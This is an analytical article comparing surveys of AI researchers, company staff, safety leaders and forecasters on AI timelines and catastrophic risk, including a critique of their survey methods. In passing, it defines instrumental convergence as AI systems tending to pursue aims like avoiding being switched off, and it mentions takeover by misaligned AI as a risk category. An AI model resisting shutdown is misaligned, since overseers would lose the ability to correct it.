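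Researchers are less enthusiastic when the question is about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI system would give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. The pattern was the same in 2022, although respondents in both rounds rated the problem as more important, more valuable to work on and harder than respondents in 2016 had.

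Researchers can call a problem important and hard and still doubt that it deserves extra work now. They may think that they can't study it properly until more advanced systems exist, or that such a hard problem will yield few results for the effort. Either way, citing the 72% as support for alignment research in particular overstates what the figure shows.

Opinion on the speed of development was almost evenly split in 2024. The survey asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Faster and slower progress each got 34%, and 29% chose the current speed. A year earlier, 39% had preferred faster progress and 35% slower. Support for "much slower" progress grew from 5% to 9%.

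This split may no longer describe opinion in the field. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The two results aren't directly comparable, because AI Impacts asks about progress in AI as a whole and tells respondents to assume that any change in speed affects every project equally.

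In 2023, 55% of respondents also said that people's worries about future risks from AI came to a large extent, or almost entirely, from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet at least half of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more on every version of the question. Even among those who expected HLMI to do more good than harm, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

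### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

The main criticism of the AI Impacts figures is that people who fear AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future. Self-selection can make a large difference to answers on this subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event on existential risk at Harvard University. Before the event began, their median answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question was in the 40–60% range. The changed wording and the later date may explain some of the gap between this result and the AI Impacts figures, but people who choose to attend such an event are a poor guide to what AI researchers think.

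Katja Grace answers this criticism in detail in the AI Impacts FAQ. One of her arguments concerns people who abandon the survey when they see questions about extinction. In 2023, 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, and at least 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. Even if everyone who started the survey but dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%, so their missing answers cannot explain the result.

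It doesn't cover people who looked at the questions and left. In 2023, 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. They could see three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many of them probably left for other reasons. If all 492 had given a 0% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the share of people giving at least 5% would drop from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%.

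Most people who didn't take part never opened the survey. Grace's best evidence on whether they differ from those who did comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they fear extinction. Their median estimate of that risk in 2023 was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the subject.

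This is strong evidence that activists didn't produce the 5% median, but it can't show how many sceptics chose not to take part. People who consider the whole subject misguided have usually thought about it, as Thomas Dietterich had before he declined his invitation, and removing the most interested respondents doesn't add these people to the sample.

Grace thinks that few researchers decline to take part because of their opinions. She mentions a tiny informal poll that suggested around 10% of non-respondents do, but she doubts the figure is that high and argues that the effect would be small even if it were. Her argument holds for the 2023 median. If 10% of the non-respondents were sceptics who would all have answered 0%, and the rest resembled the people who answered, the share of all invited researchers giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance would be 53% instead of 58%, and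 the median would still be 5%.

The margin isn't large, though, because the median would fall below 5% if such sceptics made up more than about 16% of the non-respondents. In 2024 the organisers asked people who didn't want to take part to say why. Twelve did, and two of them (17%) mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems. Twelve people out of almost 20,000 are too few to give a reliable percentage.

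The 2024 median of 10% is much more fragile. Only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so including sceptics who did not respond could bring the median back to about 5% if they made up just 2% or 3% of non-respondents. Grace's check on people who had thought little about the subject used the 2023 answers, so it supports only the 5% figure.

In 2023, about 1,560 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They were 8% of those invited, so at least that share held this view, regardless of what the people who didn't respond believed. Grace says an important reason for the survey was to test the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The survey disproves that claim, whatever the true median is.

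Other critics say particular groups may be missing. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that busy senior people are less likely to reply to emailed survey invitations, and that she hadn't replied to hers. The organisers did find that authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as invitees in general. But this made little difference to the results: 59% of these highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was 48% for people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more.

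Mitchell also objected that the survey leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. This objection still applies, because none of the four venues added in 2023 specializes in ethics. The omission probably affects the ranking of concerns more than the estimated probability of extinction.

Grace similarly criticizes the UCL survey for its 4% response rate, for not reporting any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and for removing a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The last point matters least, because the UCL team kept only people who had given formal consent. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that there is probably some self-selection but don't measure it. But bias would have to be very large to change their main result. If researchers whose main worry is existential risk had been only half as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would still be below 7%.

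### Prompting, small probabilities and funding

A second group of objections concerns the questions themselves. Dietterich argues that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an extinction risk, and that some questions make respondents assume that HLMI will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complains that the survey asks about extinction without saying how it would happen.

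The 2023 answers partly address this. Only the question about the long-run effects of HLMI includes the assumption that HLMI will exist. The three questions about extinction or disempowerment don't, and their median answers were at least as high. One of the three names loss of control as the cause, and respondents who got that version were no less worried than the others.

Grace adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. That makes the survey less one-sided than its critics suggest, but every respondent still had to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that someone else had described. UCL instead asked an open question, which tests whether people raise the subject themselves, and few did. Grace also argues more generally that at least one survey should ask researchers about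 existential risk directly. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't show that the wording has no effect on the answer.

Respondents may also have little practice with small probabilities. Someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely might write 5% because it seems like a low number. The evidence for this comes from an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* discusses. They told some college graduates about the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". These graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in another way.

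Grace has several replies. A person who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to write a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 25% or more, and it is hard to believe they all meant a tiny fraction of a percent. As far as Grace knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject should have had more practice with unlikely events, yet they gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it.

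These arguments make it unlikely that rounding explains the 5% median. But AI researchers could still be susceptible to the effect that Karger and colleagues found, because it didn't depend on rounding. People in that experiment gave very different estimates after seeing different examples. AI Impacts could easily settle this by giving a random half of its respondents the lightning example and the "1 in X" format. Until someone does this, the survey can't distinguish a 5% risk from, say, a 0.5% risk.

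Dietterich complains more broadly that most respondents haven't analysed the risk carefully. Grace's own evidence supports this. The median was the same among people who had barely thought about the subject, which shows that enthusiasts didn't create the result, but also that many of the answers rest on almost no thought. Grace accepts that the answers are rough guesses. She thinks they should lead to closer study of the danger, and that nobody should base decisions on the exact numbers.

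Critics also question the survey's funding. The 2023 round received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and AI Impacts has received money from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, says that some people in AI resent its influence on the field's priorities. Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. The organisers spent about $100,000 of the survey's funding on paying respondents, a step they introduced to reduce bias.

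Outsiders can't check AI Impacts' motives, but deliberate distortion of its results would be hard to hide, because the organisers registered their plan for the 2023 analysis in advance and published the full questionnaire and the anonymized answers. Funding may have more influence on which questions a survey asks than on its results. The same applies to the UCL survey, which grew out of an interest in making decisions about AI more democratic. O'Donovan and colleagues present its 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives.

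### Familiarity with safety ideas

People who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates, which raises the question of whether learning about AI safety makes researchers more worried. To investigate this, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts which safety concepts they knew and how they reacted to common arguments about risk, and reported the results in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is an informal name for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

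In Field's survey of experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with concepts like this. Field suggests that people communicating about AI safety should therefore start by explaining the basic ideas.

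That advice assumes that familiarity leads to concern, which the survey can't show. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and those who find the subject implausible may stop reading before they learn its terms. AI Impacts gives the same warning about its own survey result. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to explain the concepts to a randomly chosen group of researchers and compare their later estimates with those of researchers who were given no explanation.

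Field also found that the experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. UCL's respondents were similarly divided, and their worries depended partly on what they expected AI to become. Among those who consider artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who don't, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype.

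## Surveys of safety leaders, company staff and invited experts

AI Impacts and UCL each wrote to thousands of researchers and used the responses they received. Other surveys cover much narrower groups, such as summit guests, one company's staff or specialists in AI risk. All these people have some claim to be experts, but their answers differ so much that a figure means little unless the reader knows who was surveyed.

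### Leaders of the safety field

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs it and decides whom to invite. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees about the chance of catastrophe, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the best use of the field's resources. They published the answers of the 59 people who consented.

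The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The median is well above the 10% in AI Impacts' latest survey, but the summit question didn't name AI as the cause, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would also count. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not turn out badly. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

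The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers adopt it. AI Impacts' question about the full automation of labor is similar, and its date was 2098. But AI Impacts asks about every occupation, and the last tenth may be the hardest to automate. Its respondents also answered 14 months earlier. These differences could easily explain the nine years between 2033 and 2042, AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task, but it's hard to see how they could explain all 65 years between 2033 and 2098.

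The summit respondents also agreed with each other far more than AI researchers in general do. The middle half of their dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave a date later than 2045. Selection would produce this kind of agreement, because someone who expects AGI in 2100 has less reason to build a career around preventing an AI catastrophe and is less likely to attend the summit. The attendees have probably thought about the question longer than most conference authors, but their agreement adds little to the case for 2033.

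The survey also asked people who work on these risks where effort is lacking, which surveys do less often. Respondents rated whether the community should put more or fewer resources into reducing each danger, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). They most wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, which averaged +0.78, with 43 of the 59 respondents in favour of more. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards less.

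Respondents could also pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth.

This does not necessarily contradict the 72% of AI Impacts' respondents who want society to give safety research a higher priority. The summit question was about how one community should direct its next resources, and a person can think that technical research needs more money from society while this community should spend its own on something else. The wording also left unclear whether the total was fixed, and anyone who assumed it was had to mark something down. Attendees who wrote essays for the summit broadly agreed that the field is shorter of talented people than of money, which a count of grants would not show.

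One critic called the survey an echo chamber, saying that the organisers invite people partly for their views, give them essays in which prominent members of the same circle call for more work on human takeover, and then poll them. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which essays were most prominent, and that many people probably answered before reading them. This weakens the claim that the essays produced the result, but not the objection that people were invited partly for their views. Other commenters listed groups with different outlooks, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers, and one attendee thought only about half of these groups were decently represented.

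### Staff at an AI company

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, polled 1,334 of its staff, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, weighting their answers to match the national population. Sacher and colleagues report that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, and 44% expected this, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. A five-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance in samples this large, so public opinion may be moving quickly.

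On average, staff think AI will be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers think it will be able to do 28% of theirs.

Anthropic staff often get to try unreleased models and have larger budgets for using AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, says Anthropic published the results because it is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, so its experience may show what is coming elsewhere.

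It isn't clear how much of the gap this explains. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* points out that staff and the public nearly agree about what AI can do today. About a quarter of each group think a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. They differ about the future, with nine in ten staff expecting AI to manage such a study by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. If inside knowledge were the main cause, the two groups would probably disagree about current systems too.

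That argument is suggestive but inconclusive. Staff who have seen several generations of models inside the company may know more about how fast models improve than about how good they are at any one moment. The two groups could also arrive at the same figure for today in different ways, with staff drawing on experience and the public partly guessing.

Differences in occupation explain some of the gap, since many Americans do physical or service work that AI can't easily take over. But even US workers in computing, engineering and science who use AI regularly expect it to be able to do only 40% of their work by 2030. Comparing staff with this group instead of all workers narrows the 47-point gap by about a quarter.

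Anthropic employees who own shares would also gain if investors came to share their optimism about AI, because the company's value depends heavily on what investors think AI will be able to do. By the autumn of 2026 it had filed papers for a share listing, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But the staff's answers don't read like advertising. Most of them expect US unemployment to exceed 12% by 2030, up from 4.2% now. Their answers also imply economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, nearly eight times last year's rate, and a forecast that high could make them seem less credible to investors.

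Self-selection is probably a bigger problem than deliberate exaggeration, and working among like-minded colleagues may strengthen its effect. For some of the tasks in the survey, between 19% and 40% of the public think AI will never be able to do them, compared with at most 2% of staff.

Pew Research Center's independent survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the gap isn't limited to this company. It compared AI experts with 5,410 US adults in 2024 and found that the two groups differed widely in both their predictions and their enthusiasm. Neither comparison can show which group is right, but the forecasts for 2027 are specific enough to check soon.

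### Risk specialists who see one another's reasoning

In a *Delphi study*, respondents answer several times, rather than once and alone as in an ordinary survey. Between rounds they see what the others said, without knowing who said it. This is meant to let people correct misunderstandings and learn from good arguments without deferring to whoever is most senior.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports such a study, run in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. It recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and covered 24 types of AI risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. For each risk in their own area, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they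 are, and once assuming that both make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They also gave written reasons for their ratings. Before the next round, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons for them, and could revise their own. All three rounds were completed by 214 people.

The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe overall.

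| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

With practical efforts to reduce the risks, only five stayed above 10%, although all 24 stayed above 5%.

These figures look alarming next to the AI Impacts medians, which cover a much longer period, mainly because the Delphi study defines a catastrophe more broadly. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like privacy or democracy. $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because some of the risks already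 cost more than that annually. They accept that their thresholds aren't equivalent and that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm. A person who gave 12% for false information may have been thinking of lost money or a collapse of democracy, without any deaths.

The percentages are also means, so a very worried minority could have raised them. This matters because the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. The rounds of feedback didn't remove that disagreement, and the researchers didn't apply their test for consensus to the severity ratings.

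Readers also can't add up the 18 estimates or reduce them to one. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that the experts saw a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm in the next five years. They gave a higher chance for dangerous capabilities alone, so 10% can't be their estimate for all the risks together. The researchers didn't ask for a combined probability, and the risks aren't independent, since a single cyberattack could fall under several headings. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%.

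Recruitment probably also raised the estimates. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and people who think the risks are trivial rarely have either. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through referrals, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, so there is no response rate for them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew best, which may also be the ones that worry them most. As a result, some risks had as few as 34 raters.

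The researchers acknowledge most of this, and note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The specialists' ranking of the risks is more trustworthy than their percentages, because a general tendency to answer too high would affect all 24 risks. The ranking is less reliable, though, if some groups of specialists exaggerate more than others.

### Members of a scientific society

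The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) produced the most widely quoted evidence of scepticism. Its president at the time, Francesca Rossi, chose 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of the field, with chapters on 17 topics. The researchers included Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to answer the AI Impacts survey. AAAI also surveyed its wider community, and each chapter of the report includes a summary of the responses (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

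In the chapter on AGI, 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. TechSpot presented this as the view of 76% of all 475 researchers, but respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). The report warns that respondents on embodied AI were self-selected. If the AGI questions drew similar shares, the 76% is based on roughly 150 to 260 people.

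News coverage also changed what respondents had said. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions language models, while the question covered all current approaches. More importantly, the question wasn't about when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects a new method next year, and AGI soon afterwards, would also have answered "unlikely".

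The answer is now more than a year and a half old, and "current AI approaches" meant those of early 2025. AAAI's chapter on reasoning described "large reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step, as a promising area of research. Companies have since made this kind of training central to their products and built systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Mowshowitz reprints a list of Anthropic's activities that includes the claim that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. The question didn't define what would count as a new approach rather than a scaled-up version of the 2025 ones, so respondents who said "unlikely" and those who said "likely" can both see such systems as confirming their answer. The 76% figure doesn't support a prediction that progress would soon stall, though many readers took it that way, and progress hasn't stalled.

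According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52% of researchers in an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The same poll was the basis for Sandle's headline about researchers sounding the alarm. It reached only 103 people, so chance alone could move the 52% figure by about ten percentage points either way.

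### What the groups know and what they stand to gain

| Group | How people got in | Answers | Access to unreleased systems | Possible interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | Invitation, then consent to publication | 59 | Depends on employer | Careers and funding depend on the risk being serious |
| Anthropic staff | Being hired | 1,334 | Often | The company gains from high expectations |
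| Delphi experts | Invitation, referral or self-nomination, then screening | 272 | Depends on employer | Many work on AI risk |
| AAAI community | Survey of the society's community | 475 | Mostly none | Two-thirds are academics, who rarely have the means to scale models |

The last entry is easy to overlook, because people usually look for bias in companies and campaigners. AAAI notes that the scale and cost of the leading models keep universities from developing them. If scaling were all that AGI required, academic researchers would have little to contribute to it. Many of the respondents also seem attached to an older tradition that builds AI from explicit rules and logic. About 62% thought such techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. They may be right, but they have as much reason to hope so as Anthropic's staff have to hope they are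 wrong.

The people who have used the most advanced AI systems usually work for the companies that sell them, so excluding company staff because they have a stake in the answer also excludes the best-informed respondents. A partial remedy is to give more weight to answers that go against a group's interests, such as the staff's forecast of high unemployment or the summit attendees' lukewarm support for more technical safety research.

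Each of these four surveys used its own questions, so their results can't show how much of the difference between them is due to who was surveyed. Measuring that would require asking different groups the same questions at the same time, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panel.

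## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: asking the same people every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started its panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. About once a month, computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers answer five or six questions, and superforecasters and members of the American public answer the same ones. Most questions concern outcomes that someone will eventually measure, such as the share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030, so the institute can later check who was right.

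### Who is on the panel

In the first three monthly surveys, or "waves", 339 experts completed at least one questionnaire: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.

The institute wanted to survey the experts officials would be most likely to consult, rather than a representative sample of everyone who works on AI. It listed highly cited researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, contributors to leading AI models and staff at policy organisations. It added people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the main lists had 4,013 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed a survey. The completion rate was 11% for the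 policy list and 3.5% for the industry list.

People with ties to effective altruism, which the institute defined broadly enough to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. The institute corrected for this by weighting the answers until the panel resembled the original list on both measures, as well as age, experience, gender, education and continent. The weighting hardly changed any result, so the high share of people with ties to effective altruism doesn't seem to drive the forecasts. Weighting is a less reliable correction for the shortage of company staff, because it counts those who joined about twice as much, and they may think differently from colleagues who didn't want to spend most of an hour on forecasts every month.

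The superforecasters came through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of unusually accurate forecasters. Most people on the list finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran on geopolitical questions. The others qualified through their forecasts on the company's public site. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* summarizes, found that superforecasters could predict which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That period is much shorter than the one covered by the panel's questions about 2040 or 2100.

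Experts receive $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and superforecasters receive $1,000. Members of the public get $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. AI Impacts' questionnaire took 16 minutes. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute gives prizes for the best explanations.

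### How the institute scores and combines forecasts

There are prizes for accuracy too, which most surveys of AI researchers don't offer. For questions about whether something will happen, the institute uses the *Brier score*, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a panelist believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports the probability p. The penalty they should expect is

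0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²

A panelist who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 90% and 0.30 if they report 100%, so they do best by reporting what they believe. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that large prizes for the top few could weaken this incentive, because a person who wants to come first may gamble on an extreme forecast.

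For quantities such as electricity use, panelists usually give three numbers: a central estimate, a low one they think has a 25% chance of being too high, and a high one they think has a 25% chance of being too low. The institute reports the middle of the experts' central estimates, after weighting, as what "the median expert" expects.

The institute also fits a curve to each person's three numbers and mixes the curves, much as AI Impacts does. It then splits the total spread, measured as variance, into two parts:

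total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Across the early questions, 49% of the experts' total uncertainty came from individual experts being unsure and 51% from disagreement between them. A survey that asks for a single best guess can detect only the disagreement, so by this measure it would make the future look about twice as predictable as the experts think it is.

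### What the panel expected in 2025

The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median expert also expected AI's share of US electricity use to rise from about 1% to 7%, and the share of American adults who use AI for companionship every day to rise from 6% to 15%. These changes are large, but far smaller than those the heads of leading AI companies were predicting. Elon Musk, for example, had endorsed a claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, while the median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2%.

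The experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. The institute ran 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, and 7.8% of them showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This is surprising because company staff in the Anthropic poll expected much faster progress than other people did. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and comparisons between groups of this size can miss moderate differences. The panel therefore shows that experts in the AI industry don't make very different forecasts from other experts, but it provides little evidence about the few companies at the frontier.

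The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts the institute could compare. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they didn't, they usually expected less progress. For instance, they thought driverless cars would provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the experts said 20% and the public 12%.

The experts also disagreed widely with each other. A quarter of them predicted that 10% or less of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, and another quarter predicted 50% or more.

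### How the same people changed their minds

The institute repeated a Wave 1 question for the first time in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7. Electricity, a "technology of the century", is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist divides 100% among levels 5 to 10, and the institute calculates the panelist's average level, so 50% each on levels 7 and 8 gives 7.5.

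The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who completed both waves:

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All three groups came to expect a larger effect. Superforecasters moved the most, which halved the gap between them and the experts, while the gap between the experts and the public grew. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

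Although the average forecast rose only slightly, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Two surveys of different people would have shown only the small average rise, not these individual changes. Some of the changes must be noise, since few people would give exactly the same percentages if asked such a vague question again nine months later.

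The reason for the rise is harder to establish. AI models improved a lot between the two waves, which may fully explain it. But the institute had also published the Wave 1 results by then, so superforecasters could see that experts expected a larger effect than they did. If some adjusted their forecasts for that reason, part of the convergence comes from being on the panel. A one-off survey doesn't have this problem, because its respondents haven't seen each other's answers.

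Dropout could also distort the comparison, though probably not by much. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between Waves 1 and 2, then by 4% between Waves 2 and 3. Wave 8 still had 264 of the experts and superforecasters who had answered in Wave 1, which must be at least about two-thirds of them. If the people who lost interest were mainly those who found the subject overblown, the remaining panel would lean towards expecting larger effects. But the table compares the same people at both dates, so this can't have produced the rise. The rise would be unrepresentative only if the people who left would have changed their forecasts differently.

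### When the panel expects AGI

In the same wave, panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the year they would expect this to happen if it does. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

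The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050. Superforecasters, who in 2025 had usually expected less progress than the experts, gave the same probability and a slightly earlier year, 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misread because it assumes the panel will agree at some point this century that AGI has arrived. An expert who gives that an 80% chance, and a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 if it happens at all, thinks there is a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050. For that expert, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The median expert put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% around 2057. This is approximate, since the medians come from different answers, but 2057 is a fairer date than 2050 to compare with other surveys.

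The panel's forecast is 15 years later than the 2042 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for machines that can do every task, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work and so should be easier to meet. The mix of professions probably isn't the cause, since the panel's computer scientists and economists make similar forecasts. Part of the difference may come from the requirement that most of the panel agree that AGI has arrived. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 may expect the argument over whether it is AGI to take several more years.

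### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

The most contested result comes from a Wave 1 question that described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields in the rapid one. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' estimates averaged 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. In the first version of its paper, the institute reported the 23% as the chance that the average expert gave the rapid scenario.

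A share of votes isn't a probability, as election forecasts make clear: a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. For the panel, the two numbers are related like this:

expected share for "rapid" = (chance of rapid progress × share choosing "rapid" if it happens) + (chance of no rapid progress × share choosing "rapid" anyway)

Dana and Eli are two invented panelists. Dana thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but believes that a fifth of the panel are enthusiasts who will call any progress rapid. Eli thinks rapid progress is much more likely than Dana does and trusts the panel to judge the pace perfectly.

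| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 4% | 23% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | 95% | 100% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 20% | 0% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

Dana and Eli should both answer 23%. If a reader takes that figure as the probability of rapid progress, it will match Eli's estimate but be almost six times Dana's.

Eli's answer is also odd because Eli expects either everyone or no one to choose "rapid", so 23% is a result Eli considers impossible. It is still Eli's best answer because the institute scores this type of question by squared error, and the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, has the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty were the absolute error, Eli's best answer would be 0%, the more likely outcome.

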